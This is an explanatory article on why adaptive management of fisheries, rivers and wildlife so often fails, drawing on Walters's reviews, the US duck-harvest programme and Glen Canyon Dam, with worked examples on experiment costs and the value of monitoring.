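# Why adaptive management often fails in environmental practice

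## What is adaptive management, and how often does it fail?

Adaptive management is a way of managing rivers, forests, fish stocks and other natural resources when it is uncertain how they will respond. Managers state competing hypotheses about the system, act in ways that test them, monitor the results and revise their policy. Everyday decisions, such as how many fish a fleet may catch, then also serve as experiments. Agencies in many countries promise adaptive management in their plans, but far fewer carry it out. The size of that gap depends a good deal on what one counts.

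The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the 1970s at the University of British Columbia and with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) offered an alternative to the environmental impact statement, a long catalogue of a project's possible effects. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of the book for officials, shows what can go wrong when nobody revises a policy. Canadian foresters had sprayed insecticide for years to protect trees from an insect called the spruce budworm, and the spraying had left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks. Holling's group instead proposed a series of workshops in which scientists, managers and people with conflicting interests would build a computer model of the problem, collect the data it lacked, and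 return to compare policies. Monitoring and revision would continue after the agency chose a policy.

*Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (Walters 1986) put deliberate experiments at the centre of the approach. Its opening example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. In records from 1939 to 1973, the number of fish available to the fishery rose roughly in line with the number of adults that had spawned four years earlier. This suggested that the fleet had been catching too many fish and that letting more spawn would increase later catches. However, it was unclear how many more should spawn, because infinitely many curves fitted the record. Walters drew two of them.

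S is the number of spawners and R is the number of fish that result, both in millions. One curve is R = S·exp(1.96 − 0.44S), which rises to a peak and then falls, as it might if disease spread on crowded spawning grounds. The other is R = S/(0.1237 + 0.1025S), which rises and levels off. The formulas give 4.6 and 4.4 million fish at one million spawners, and 5.9 and 6.1 million at two million. The curves differ greatly only well above two million spawners. At four million, the first gives 4.9 million fish and the second 7.5 million. Walters also assumed chance variation of about 30 per cent from year to year, enough to hide the small differences at low spawner numbers. Fishing at the customary level for another thirty years would therefore not have shown which curve was right.

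In the salmon example, the cycle starts with objectives. Walters thought that most analyses of resource policy went wrong at this step, because managers have hidden aims (avoiding a row with fishermen, say) as well as stated ones. Next come the rival models, precise enough for at least one of them to turn out wrong. The third step is an action whose results the models predict differently, such as letting four million fish spawn. A slow rise towards two million, which was an actual recommendation for the Fraser, would reduce the fleet's catch and give almost no evidence about which model is right, since the two curves are only 3 per cent apart there. Managers then count the returning fish for enough years to tell the models apart despite chance variation. Finally, they give more credence to the curve that predicted better, use it to set the next catch limits, and start again. Westgate, Likens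 and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, divide the same cycle into six steps and want stakeholders involved from the first.

### Active, passive, or trial and error

Letting four million salmon spawn partly to see what happens is an example of *active* adaptive management, in which managers deliberately vary their actions to tell competing hypotheses apart. In the *passive* form, they follow one best-guess policy, monitor it and update the hypothesis behind it. The passive form is usually easier to carry out and often cheaper, and Westgate and colleagues consider it the logical choice where more information would hardly improve the outcome. But it may not produce the data needed to tell the hypotheses apart. If the best guess keeps the salmon run near one million spawners, each year adds another data point where both curves predict the same result.

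In trial and error, unlike adaptive management, managers change course when something seems to go wrong, without a prior hypothesis or a planned test. A manager who cuts the catch after a bad year and sees a good run four years later cannot tell whether the cut or the weather caused it.

People in the field often define adaptive management differently. In *Adaptive management*, Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012) collected the definitions in sixteen papers from a single year and found little agreement. One paper defined the passive form simply as trial and error. Rist and colleagues would keep "passive" for programmes that formally compare results with what managers expected. Without that comparison, they argue, "passive adaptive management" is a new label for ordinary good practice.

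### The cycle at work: American duck hunting

The standard example of a working programme is the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's system for setting duck-hunting rules, in use since 1995. According to the agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), each year's data come from aerial surveys, leg bands and hunter questionnaires. The agency then chooses a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season separately for each of the country's four flyways, or migration routes. For mid-continent mallards, the most commonly hunted ducks, the objective is the largest total harvest over the long term. The 2024 survey estimates were 6.61 million of these mallards and 5.16 million of the ponds they breed on, and the resulting calculation favoured a liberal season in 2025.

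For most of the programme's life, the calculation used rival models of the mallard population. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2012) identifies two questions on which they differed. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive, so that every duck shot is one duck fewer, or compensatory, so that hunters partly take birds that would have died anyway. The second was whether breeding success drops steeply or only slightly as the population grows. Two answers to each question gave four models. Each had a weight, the probability that it was the right one. Every year the agency multiplied each model's weight by the probability the model had given to the new survey count, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. If two models start with equal weights and the count was twice as probable under the first, the weights become 67 and 33 per cent. This method,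 Bayes's rule, lets the agency accumulate evidence from year to year without closing a hunting season as an experiment.

Evidence can accumulate very slowly. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003) gave a fairly firm answer on breeding success, putting 91 per cent of the weight on models in which it drops only slightly as the population grows. On hunting deaths, the models with additive mortality held 58 per cent. Four years later the agency reported 90 and 60 per cent, and called the evidence on hunting deaths "equivocal". Part of the reason is probably that the agency's action hardly changed. It ran liberal seasons from 2002 to 2006, and hunters took about 11 per cent of adult males a year. It also expected 11 per cent from a liberal season in 2025. This is the same problem as with salmon. Rist and colleagues accurately describe the programme as one that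 reduces uncertainty without experimenting.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service last updated the weights for these mallards in 2019, and it now uses a single population model and re-estimates its parameters every year. It still uses updated weights in its decisions on black ducks, scaup and eastern mallards. In August 2026 the agency replaced the annual federal rulemaking with memoranda, though according to its *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026), it will still decide harvest levels each year.

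Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, a recent essay on why institutions fail to learn, rate this as one of the most sophisticated adaptive programmes but are still not satisfied with it. They write that managers came to see the largest possible harvest as a poor measure of what hunters valued, which was taking part and enjoying it, though the 2025 mallard strategy kept the old objective. A larger gap is that a 2012 revision of the North American Waterfowl Management Plan called for managing hunting and wetlands together, but separate authorities still run the two. Water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than hunting at present levels does, according to the biologists in Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* (2026), so the programme's managers are learning about the weaker influence, which is the one they control.

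### Counting the failures

Whether that is a success depends on what counts as failure, and writers on adaptive management use the word in at least three senses. It can mean that the agency never ran an experiment, that it ran one or monitored for decades and still could not tell which hypothesis was right, or that the environment did not improve. A well-designed test which shows that an expensive restoration measure does nothing is a success by the first two standards and a failure by the third. IIASA's 1979 booklet judged programmes by learning, so a programme with unforeseen results had not failed if people used those results to improve policy.

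The most quoted count uses the first standard. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, looked back on 25 planning exercises over twenty years. Seven had led to relatively large management experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two more cases the planners could not find a practical experiment to propose. The other sixteen had vanished without a visible product or were stuck in endless rounds of modelling. (Walters traced the low rate to institutions, including their fear of cost and risk.)

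These cases all come from one person's work on rivers and coasts, and nobody else can check the list. Walters also treated "adaptive" and "experimental" management as synonyms, so a careful passive programme like the one for ducks would not have counted as a success. The list could also understate failure, since agencies that invited a founder of the method to help were presumably keener than most. Still, Walters was judging whether an experiment went ahead, which is hard for a participant to get wrong.

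Ten years later, Walters reviewed more than 100 cases in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007). Most were failures "in the sense that no experimental management program was ever implemented", and the few that started had serious trouble with monitoring. Walters blamed problems with money and leadership, and officials' reluctance to admit uncertainty. The paper gives no failure rate more precise than "most", and that again counts experiments that never happened, so it isn't evidence that two decades of adaptive management left rivers worse off.

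Westgate and colleagues counted publications instead. In October 2011, they found 1,336 articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation that used the term "adaptive management", and they read the 316 that stressed it most. Only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice, and those described 54 separate projects. The paper's abstract says that 13 of these projects had published monitoring data. The results section is more informative. It reports that 27 projects, or half, had quantitative results, and that 13, about a quarter, compared their results with a conceptual model of the system. Without a prior idea of how the system works, there is not much to learn from the results.

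Of the 1,336 articles, 61, just under 5 per cent, described projects under way or finished. This is not a success rate, because most of the articles only recommend the method, discuss it or mention it in passing. A fairer warning sign is that another 58 articles, nearly as many, described projects still being set up. Westgate and colleagues suggest that either adaptive management had recently boomed or projects tend never to get past planning. They found some support for the boom, since many of those 58 articles were new.

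Any search of journals also misses projects that agencies never wrote up, or wrote up under another name. The number missed is unknown, but Westgate and colleagues may have missed some in fisheries, where adaptive management began. They found no fisheries project that claimed to practise it, yet in 1997 Walters had mentioned a large experiment in progress on the Great Barrier Reef, designed through the workshop method to test the effects of fishing.

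There is almost no evidence on the third standard, whether the environment did better. Rist and colleagues reviewed 187 papers published in 2009, and only 15 (8 per cent) reported applying adaptive management. On average, those 15 covered fewer than five of the eight components that the review took from Holling and Walters. Nine claimed success, one reported failure and five reported neither. From this, Rist and colleagues conclude that neither of the field's two accounts of adaptive management is "wholly accurate". It is not the well-tested method that its promoters describe, but the published record does not show that it fails wherever people try it.

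The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The managers and researchers themselves judged the nine cases to be successes, and people seldom write papers about projects that collapsed. Some of the nine claimed only informative monitoring or better relations with stakeholders. One was a modelling study with no fieldwork, and another had not yet completed its first cycle. None of the 15 papers compared the results with what a conventional approach would have achieved, so even a real improvement could not be credited to adaptive management. As Rist and colleagues point out, the lack of comparison also weakens the pessimists' case, because shortage of money and quarrelling stakeholders can make any kind of management fail.

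Later work has counted obstacles instead of projects. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on wildlife in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (2023). They sorted every mention of an obstacle into one of 16 kinds, and separated mentions with empirical support from those that only repeated earlier literature. Of the supported mentions, 73 per cent concerned the management process, such as vague objectives, lack of staff or poor exchange of knowledge. Another 14 per cent concerned laws and institutions, and 13 per cent concerned the ecosystem, such as a flood that ruins a trial.

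This doesn't prove that managers are mostly to blame. The process group contains 11 of the 16 kinds of obstacle, or 69 per cent, so its 73 per cent share is close to what an even spread would produce. The figures also count mentions in papers, regardless of how much harm each obstacle did, so an obstacle that ten authors noticed and worked around counts for more than one that ended a single project.

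## Why do managers so rarely run the experiment?

The 1997 paper in which Walters tallied 25 planning exercises also gives four reasons why management experiments, meaning planned changes in real management made partly to learn their effect, so seldom went ahead. Agencies built more detailed models instead, experiments looked too expensive or too dangerous, officials and scientists had programmes and reputations to protect, and people who all wanted a healthier ecosystem disagreed about which species should benefit. These reasons are a better guide than counts of obstacles to why a particular agency turned down a particular test. Walters was arguing from experience, though, and did not estimate how often each reason was decisive.

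### Modelling instead of testing

In seven of the exercises, agencies spent heavily on data collection and complex simulation after the first workshop model. Some of the new models simulated coastal currents in three dimensions, and others tracked individual fish. At one workshop, an agency representative called the participants' work "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace. The agencies hoped that enough detail would reveal the best policy without the need to experiment on a river.

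Walters thought this hope was mistaken for several reasons. Water flow has to be simulated in steps of minutes or hours, while fish and marsh plants respond over years or decades, so modellers must average over countless small events without knowing which ones matter. Adding detail also adds parameters, which leaves less field data to estimate each one. The errors don't reliably cancel out either. To predict the number of young fish per adult, a model multiplies the number of eggs by the survival rates of eggs, fry and juveniles. If the estimate of egg survival is twice the true rate, the prediction doubles too, however accurate the other figures are.

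Better computers and more fieldwork might ease some of these problems, but not confounding. When several causes changed together, no one can tell from the historical record which one produced the effect. Modellers check their models against that record, so several models can fit it and still predict quite different futures.

This happened with the wading birds of the Florida Everglades. Their numbers fell drastically as farms replaced much of the marsh and engineers controlled the water in the rest with dikes and canals. By the early 1980s, most people involved blamed habitat loss and nest failures caused by the altered seasonal pattern of water. *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) set out two other explanations. At least one species, the white ibis, may have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas because of changes there. Or the birds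 may have relied on shallow marshes at the edge of the Everglades for food early in the season, and those marshes had since been drained for farms and towns.

All three explanations fit the decline, but they lead to different predictions. In 1985 managers adopted the Rainfall Plan, which released water into Everglades National Park in a more natural pattern. The birds should recover under the plan if the pattern of water was the problem, but not if they had found better sites elsewhere or had lost the marsh edges, which the plan mostly didn't reach. Walters and Holling pointed out that if the birds did not recover, monitoring inside the park would not show why. To tell the explanations apart, managers would have needed to count birds far beyond the park and probably restore some of the marsh edges.

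Four years later, Fleming and colleagues (1994) wrote in *Importance of Landscape Heterogeneity to Wood Storks in the Florida Everglades* that nobody had yet rigorously investigated the causes of the decline. By then or soon afterwards, modellers were simulating individual birds. Walters expected these simulations to show that water management could explain the decline, but nobody had doubted that it could. The simulations could not rule out a cause outside the area they covered.

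In 1997, Van Winkle and other fisheries modellers argued that models of fish and river habitat could be reasonably accurate and much cheaper than adaptive management. Walters replied that their evidence came from models tested by changing a river's flow, which is a management experiment.

Modelling can still rule out some possible causes. On the Kootenai River, which runs through Montana and British Columbia, endangered white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after Libby Dam was built. Walters and Josh Korman modelled three possible causes. Loss of backwater habitat should have caused the failure many years earlier than it happened, and loss of nutrients several years later. Only the reduction in summer flows fitted the timing, so managers could avoid paying to fertilise the river for the sturgeon. The method worked here because the suspected causes would have taken effect at different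 times.

### What an experiment costs

Managers cannot always replace a costly experiment with a smaller, cheaper one. When Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed letting more sockeye salmon spawn throughout the Fraser River, government biologists suggested trying it on one or a few spawning grounds, to spare the fishing fleet. Walters and Hilborn objected that large numbers of salmon might spread out and recolonise empty parts of the river, and that a local trial would miss this. Pink salmon had already recolonised the upper Fraser after a landslide early in the century virtually eliminated them there. A few thousand appeared in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

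Agencies therefore cannot avoid the cost of a full-scale experiment, and Walters argued that they usually compare it with the wrong thing. On the Hudson River in New York, for example, nuclear power plants draw in fish larvae with their cooling water. Environmental groups wanted the New York Power Authority to build cooling towers, at a cost of up to $1 billion, but it was unclear whether the towers would help. When fishery closures in the mid-1980s led to a huge increase in striped bass larvae, the number of juveniles apparently did not rise. Hilborn and colleagues inferred that survival falls as larvae become more crowded, in which case the plants might be killing fish that would have died anyway. Another biologist, R. B. Deriso, pointed out that better sewage treatment had made the river less fertile over the same years, which could equally explain the figures.

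One proposed experiment was to synchronise the plants' refuelling shutdowns, so that years of heavy and light larval losses alternated. This would have cost several million dollars a year in lost fuel and bought-in electricity. Walters argued that carrying on as before also has a cost, because a court or legislature might order the towers, which would cost $1 billion. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $100 million.

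The 10 per cent is Walters's illustration, and $1 billion was the top of the range. If the experiment cost $5 million a year for ten years, the total would be $50 million. Ignoring discounting, it would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of an order from 10 per cent to 5 per cent or less.

Walters described the expected cost of resisting change in such cases as "radically higher" than that of an experiment, but on these numbers it is only twice as high. A bigger difficulty is that the experiment could show that the plants were doing serious harm, which would make an order for towers almost certain. If 10 per cent is already a fair estimate of the chance that the evidence will end up favouring towers, testing does not lower that chance on average, because the possible bad news balances the possible good news. The Power Authority's $50 million could protect it only against an order for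 towers that the fish did not need. The public gains from a clear answer either way, but the authority gains financially only if the answer is that towers are unnecessary. Walters acknowledged this gamble in the paper's closing list of unanswered questions.

Discounting makes experiments look even worse. Fish and other vertebrates usually take at least a decade or two to show their full response, so the costs come now and most of the benefits much later. Economists divide a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. Suppose the Hudson experiment were certain to save $100 million, but only in its twentieth year. That saving would be worth about $55 million today at 3 per cent and $31 million at 6 per cent. The table also discounts the assumed cost, with payments at the end of each year.

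| $ million, present value | No discounting | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving of 100 in year 20 | 100.0 | 55.4 | 31.2 |
| Cost of 5 a year for ten years | 50.0 | 42.7 | 36.8 |
| Net gain or loss | +50.0 | +12.7 | −5.6 |

The same experiment is worth running at a discount rate of 3 per cent but not at 6. Walters answered that societies already accept losses for the sake of later generations when they create parks or limit logging, and should pay for knowledge on the same grounds. That is a reasonable argument for a low discount rate, but it does not show that any particular experiment is worth the money.

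Walters and Green (1997), in *Valuation of experimental management options for ecological systems*, proposed valuing a management experiment by adding up the expected value during the experiment and afterwards, averaged over the rival hypotheses. By this measure, an expensive experiment can be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the odds of choosing the wrong policy and its results apply in many places. They also found that the best experiment usually has less statistical power than scientists demand. Some proposals may therefore have looked unaffordable because their designers aimed for a higher standard of proof than the decision required.

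In at least one fishery, a mixed tropical one off north-west Australia, the calculation was done and the experiment was then run. *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) describes how several models fitted the fishery's data but had very different implications for managing it. According to *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999), Sainsbury calculated that one set of experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The results strongly supported one of four hypotheses, and regulators changed the rules. The process took about a decade. Lee thinks the calculation made sense there because the value of the catch was an acceptable measure of success, whereas disputes over American rivers involve trade-offs between money and environmental values that have no agreed price.

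### Why delay suits officials

On the Columbia River, in the north-west of the United States, dam operators released more water in spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, so that predators would eat fewer of them. This policy, called the "water budget", was already costing over $40 million a year in lost power, and its effect was extremely uncertain. Ocean survival, hatchery practice, habitat and other uses of the water were all changing too, so a rise or fall in salmon numbers would not have shown whether the extra water helped.

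Walters thought the remedy was obvious. Operators could have varied the spring flows in a planned sequence, or in two-year blocks that each paired a high-flow year with an ordinary one. Ten years would have given five pairs. Ocean conditions would still have varied, but not in step with the flows. Releasing the extra water only every other year would also have roughly halved the loss of power.

Walters gave three explanations of why agencies miss such chances. One is that their staff think they must sound certain to stay credible. Fisheries scientists, for example, often present estimates of fish stocks with more confidence than the data justify, because they expect the industry to seize on the most optimistic figure in any range.

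Scientists' own interests can also stand in the way of experiments. Each specialist can argue that managers need to understand currents, plankton or fish behaviour before they act, and Walters complained that administrators cannot tell which of these claims are wishful until several projects have failed. Carpenter's response to Walters, *Keystone Species and Academic-Agency Collaboration* (1998), added that universities reward quick papers on narrow problems. A young ecologist therefore takes a risk by joining a large team on an experiment that will run for many years. Carpenter noted that some large experiments had succeeded anyway, usually because a well-placed person or institution held the collaboration together, as Jim Addis did for experiments on Wisconsin lakes.

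Finally, delay can be the rational choice for the official in charge. An official who approves an experiment faces immediate protests from whoever loses water, fish or power, and embarrassment if it goes wrong. The experiment can also reveal what managers are doing, whether it works and whose interests it serves. Delay seldom has such immediate consequences. Some groups may protest even more loudly against it, but the official can often calm them by saying that it leaves time for research and careful planning. The problem may also disappear by itself, since a fish stock that seemed overfished sometimes recovers when ocean conditions improve. Lee gives a statistical reason to expect this. Problems attract attention when they are at their worst, and an extreme year is usually followed by a less extreme one whatever anybody does. Even a short delay may leave the decision to a successor.

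This is a convincing account of the incentives, but it fits almost any delay. Outsiders can't easily tell an official who is avoiding trouble from one who has concluded that the experiment is unlikely to be worthwhile. The delay on the Columbia also has a more specific explanation. Lee, a decision-maker who had tried to use adaptive management, reports that the Northwest Power Planning Council adopted it for the river's salmon in 1984. In 1990, lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act diverted the programme before its experiments had got very far. Alternating the flows would have meant planning to give salmon less help in some years, which would probably have been hard to defend in court.

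### When restoration harms a species

Laws that protect species can also work against restoration, because some rare animals have benefited from dams and canals. In the Everglades, the snail kite, a bird of prey, is abundant in one of the artificially regulated pools, and the Cape Sable sparrow nests on land that natural floods used to make unsuitable. Restoring the old flows could harm both. On the Kootenai, the higher spring flows that might save the sturgeon could damage a rainbow trout fishery that developed in the cold, steady water below the dam.

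Walters found that power companies and shippers were often more flexible in planning workshops than groups defending different parts of nature. In Australia, environmental groups bitterly opposed an experiment on the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef. They wanted more reefs closed and argued that computer models could assess those effects. Lee likewise observed that environmentalists often gain power by using the law to force an agency to act, and that they tend to deny that nature is uncertain when they do.

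A compromise may be the worst option, though it is tempting. A modest spring release from the Libby Dam could spoil the trout's spawning and still be too small for the sturgeon, and managers would probably learn little from it. Walters and Holling report that in calculations for harvested populations, the best choice in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Small experiments reduced the yield without speeding up learning much.

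Lee recommends that the parties bargain first and start an experiment only once they agree on which questions it should answer, even if they still disagree about long-term goals. This might have helped on the Hudson, where both sides could have used evidence on whether the power plants reduced the number of adult bass. Bargaining first is less promising when everyone already knows that a policy would help one species at another's expense, because the dispute is then about values.

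Walters hoped that public argument over these conflicts might eventually force agencies to change. Rogers (1998), in *Managing Science/Management Partnerships*, another response to the paper, found it discouraging for people starting adaptive programmes, but thought that bringing such problems into the open could "only lead to increased implementation". Walters's later review, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, gives little support to that prediction, since most of its cases never reached an experiment.

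### The case for refusing

Officials who refuse to run the experiment are sometimes right. Scientists have long argued about whether fishing or the environment drives the rises and falls of the Pacific halibut. The commission that manages the fish has biological records that Policansky, of the U.S. National Research Council, called superb, but they did not settle the argument. If managers cut the catch whenever the stock falls, a later recovery could be due to the cut or to better conditions. The decisive test would be to keep fishing hard during a decline and see whether the stock recovers anyway. Walters accepted that this would be very costly and risky. If fishing is the cause, the test would drive down a valuable stock.

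Someone can turn down one experiment and still believe in adaptive management. Parma, one of the two scientists who analysed experimental policies for the halibut, remained a supporter, and later warned with colleagues of "little more than continued failures" unless managers adopted the method widely.

An example from Walters and Holling shows when it makes sense for managers to refuse an experiment. Give the present policy a value of 1. An experiment that lets a fish stock grow is worth 2 if a larger stock turns out to be more productive, and 0.5 if the present stock was already the best size. If p is the probability that the present size is best, the experiment's expected value is 0.5p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 as long as p is below two-thirds. In a second example, they cut the value of success to 1.2. The experiment is then the better choice only if p is below two-sevenths, or about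 29 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but they show that a manager who is fairly confident in the present policy, or who expects only a small improvement, can reasonably decline to experiment. A manager with ten similar lakes could try the new policy on a few and risk much less, but the manager of a river basin doesn't have that option. Walters and Holling concluded that the balance of learning and risk often does not favour experiments in "single, unique, managed systems", a description that fits the Everglades and the Columbia.

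When critics worry that an experiment is risky, Walters replies that the default policy is risky too. This is a good answer if they are comparing the experiment with a safe alternative that doesn't exist. In the Everglades, leaving water management unchanged may protect the snail kite while other species continue to decline, and nobody knows how safe that policy is even for the kite.

The reply fails for the halibut because the two gambles are not equally bad. Cutting the catch during a decline is safer for the stock under either hypothesis. If the environment caused the decline, the fleet loses some income. Heavy fishing is safe for the stock only if the environmental hypothesis is right.

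It also fails when a treatment is permanent, because managers can abandon a poor default policy later but cannot undo the treatment. Fenichel's *Real options for precautionary fisheries management* uses "option value" to mean the benefit of being able to postpone an irreversible decision until more is known. That benefit depends on learning something in the meantime, so it does not justify waiting while managers only collect more confounded data. Walters recommended looking for a reversible treatment that resembles the permanent one. The Hudson shutdowns, for example, would have imitated some of the effect of cooling towers. Walters conceded that managers have to fall back on a model when no such treatment exists.

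## Why does monitoring go unfunded, and why do results rarely change decisions?

Walters's *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* names three causes that help to explain why a programme can fail even after it gets past the planning stage. Agencies lacked money for the extra monitoring that a large experiment needs, decision makers would not admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do the hard work of planning and running a complicated new programme.

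The three causes probably reinforce each other. An official who claims to know that a policy works has little reason to pay for monitoring, and without a determined leader, no one defends the monitoring budget when money is short.

### Who pays, and who benefits

Monitoring is easy to cut because its costs fall on today's managers and most of its benefits go to later ones. An agency has to pay its field crew this summer, but the results may take ten or twenty years to arrive. Skipping one survey rarely does visible harm, whereas closing a hatchery brings complaints at once. But a skipped survey leaves a permanent gap in the data, because last year's fish can't be counted this year.

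Williams and Brown (2014), in *Adaptive Management: From More Talk to Real Action*, add that managers often believe they already know what to do and would rather spend the money on conservation work than on monitoring. This is reasonable if no likely result would change their plans, but it is a poor argument where nobody has checked whether the work has any effect.

California's marine protected areas, where the state bans or restricts fishing, show how long a programme can run before a full review. Botsford and colleagues (2014) reported that by 2011 the state had set up 132 of them along more than 15 per cent of its coastline. They described monitoring and adaptive management, which was still to come, as the most challenging step. The state scheduled its first ten-yearly review of the whole network for December 2022, according to Ocean Science Trust's *Evaluating California's Marine Protected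 Area Network* (2021).

To judge whether a closure worked, biologists need counts from before it began and from similar places that stayed open, because a warm year can change fish numbers everywhere. The earliest surveys are therefore among the most valuable, but whoever paid for them in 2011 waited eleven years for the review.

### What thin monitoring does

After a budget cut, a survey crew may still report figures every year but sample fewer fish, so the figures contain less information.

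Suppose managers release extra water from a dam to help young salmon. They give a probability of 0.50 to the hypothesis that the water helps and 12 per cent of the fish will survive, and 0.50 to the hypothesis that it does nothing and 8 per cent will survive. The survey then finds that 12 per cent survived.

How much this should change their minds depends on the survey's standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. If errors are normally distributed with the same standard error s under both hypotheses, an observed survival of x is exp(4(x − 10)/s²) times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, with x and s in percentage points. With a standard error of 2 points, that ratio is 7.4 and belief in the first hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but with 8 points the ratio is only 1.13 and belief rises to 0.53.

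Managers with the poor survey would need sixteen years of results averaging 12 per cent to match one year of the good survey, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Those years must also be independent, because averaging does not remove the effect of an ocean that was unusually favourable throughout.

In the field, the difference might be between tagging about 260 fish and tagging 17, assuming that the crew can find every survivor. (The normal assumption is crude for so few fish, since it allows survival below zero. A direct calculation for two survivors out of 17 gives 0.54, so it does little harm here.)

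Managers seldom start at even odds, however, so the table also shows what happens if they are already 80 per cent sure that the water helps.

| Belief before the survey | Survival observed | Belief after, error of 2 points | Belief after, error of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0% | below 0.01 | 0.68 |

Suppose the managers would stop the releases only if their belief fell below 0.50. A result of 8 per cent from the good survey would be enough to make them stop, but no single year's result from the poor survey could, even if the crew found no survivors. Managers who ignore the poor survey are behaving sensibly, and so is the budget officer who cuts it the next year because it never changes anything. The agency's mistake was buying a survey too small to affect the decision.

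### Where the cycle breaks

Better data can also go unused. In *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management*, Allen and Gunderson (2011) write that implementation "has failed more often than not" and describe nine "pathologies" that can cause this failure.

Four of these failures stop a programme before it has tested anything. The programme leaves out people whose cooperation it needs, experiments prove too difficult, the agency keeps planning, or everyone keeps studying and discussing the problem instead of acting.

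Managers may also prevent learning by suppressing surprising results or by following a prescription they ought to be testing. On the Platte River in Nebraska, for instance, wildlife managers care about sandbars because terns and plovers nest on them. Managers who follow a rule to build sandbars, and count only sandbars, could meet their target every year without finding out whether there are more birds.

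Other failures occur at the point of decision, when an agency does not use what it has learned to change its policy, or when cautious officials avoid a hard truth. For example, some Pacific salmon may be unable to recover while certain dams stand, but an agency can spend decades adjusting hatcheries, habitat and river flows without facing that possibility. The remaining pathology, a lack of leadership, can stop a programme at any stage.

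American law also discourages agencies from revising a policy. They usually have to publish a draft, take comments and issue a final decision that opponents can challenge in court. Agencies therefore do most of their analysis before they can observe the policy's effects, and revising it later may mean repeating the whole process.

The nine pathologies are a useful checklist but less useful as an explanation, because they overlap (endless planning is hard to tell from endless discussion) and a list cannot show which of them does the most damage. *Rethinking social barriers to effective adaptive management* instead examines what the people who carry out adaptive management do and how they interpret it. That seems a better way to find out whether risk aversion caused a particular failure or is just a label someone gave it afterwards.

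### Glen Canyon Dam

The long-running adaptive management programme at Glen Canyon Dam has had money, scientists and real experiments, but its results still don't reliably determine management decisions. The dam, on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, holds back Lake Powell and traps the sand that used to build beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon.

In spring 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, released about 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for seven days. Scientists expected this artificial flood to lift sand that had built up on the riverbed over several years and leave it along the banks. Beaches did grow, but much of the sand came from existing sandbars, and much of the gain soon washed away. The scientists concluded that sand did not build up on the riverbed over several years, so a flood should come soon after a tributary had brought in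 fresh sand.

Further floods in 2004 and 2008 helped refine this idea, and in 2012 the government adopted a protocol that tied releases to the supply of sand. Schmidt's *Monitoring and Research of the Colorado River Ecosystem* cites the protocol as an example of how more than fifteen years of science had guided the river's management. The adaptive cycle worked as intended in this case, since a failed prediction led to a better hypothesis and then to a new rule.

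Fish were much harder to learn about. From 2003 to 2006, crews removed thousands of rainbow trout from a stretch of river used by the humpback chub, a threatened native fish, to test whether the trout were limiting its numbers. Chub numbers rose, but drought had lowered Lake Powell and warmed the river over the same years, and trout also declined in a stretch where nobody was removing them. In *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*, Walters judged that none of the programme's experiments had given managers unambiguous guidance, and blamed inadequate monitoring and this kind of confounding. Some results had contradicted the programme's early models, which dismayed stakeholders who had expected too much of the models.

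Walters's verdict on the floods seems too harsh, because they did change the rules for releasing water. Sand is easier to study than chub, because a flood moves it within days and surveyors can measure a beach before and after. Chub respond over years, while the river's temperature and the number of predators also change.

The programme's monitoring was criticised as inadequate, even though Schmidt called the programme well funded, at about $10 million a year. Both descriptions could be right, because the money had to cover some 400 kilometres of river and subjects from sediment to plants, fish and economics. A large total budget did not guarantee a precise estimate of any one quantity. A shortage of money therefore does not fully explain the programme's difficulties.

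As drought lowered Lake Powell, warmer water from near the surface began to pass through the dam, along with non-native fish. In 2022 biologists found smallmouth bass, which eat young chub, breeding below the dam. In the summer of 2024 Reclamation tried a "cool mix" flow, which sends colder water from deep in the reservoir through bypass tubes to make the river too cold for bass to breed. Biologists afterwards saw little or no sign of young bass. The result was promising, but it covered only one season, and Lake Powell was also higher than in 2022, which would have helped to keep the river cool.

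Water sent through the bypass tubes misses the turbines, so it generates no electricity. In August 2026 Reclamation told interested groups by email that it would not release cool water that year "due to significant hydropower generation concerns", according to the Associated Press's *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year to protect threatened fish* (2026).

The floods stopped as well. Walton (2025) reported in *Federal Water Tap, November 17, 2025* that Reclamation had cancelled that autumn's beach-building flood because of the government shutdown. The following September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided against environmental releases although conditions had met the scientific thresholds for them.

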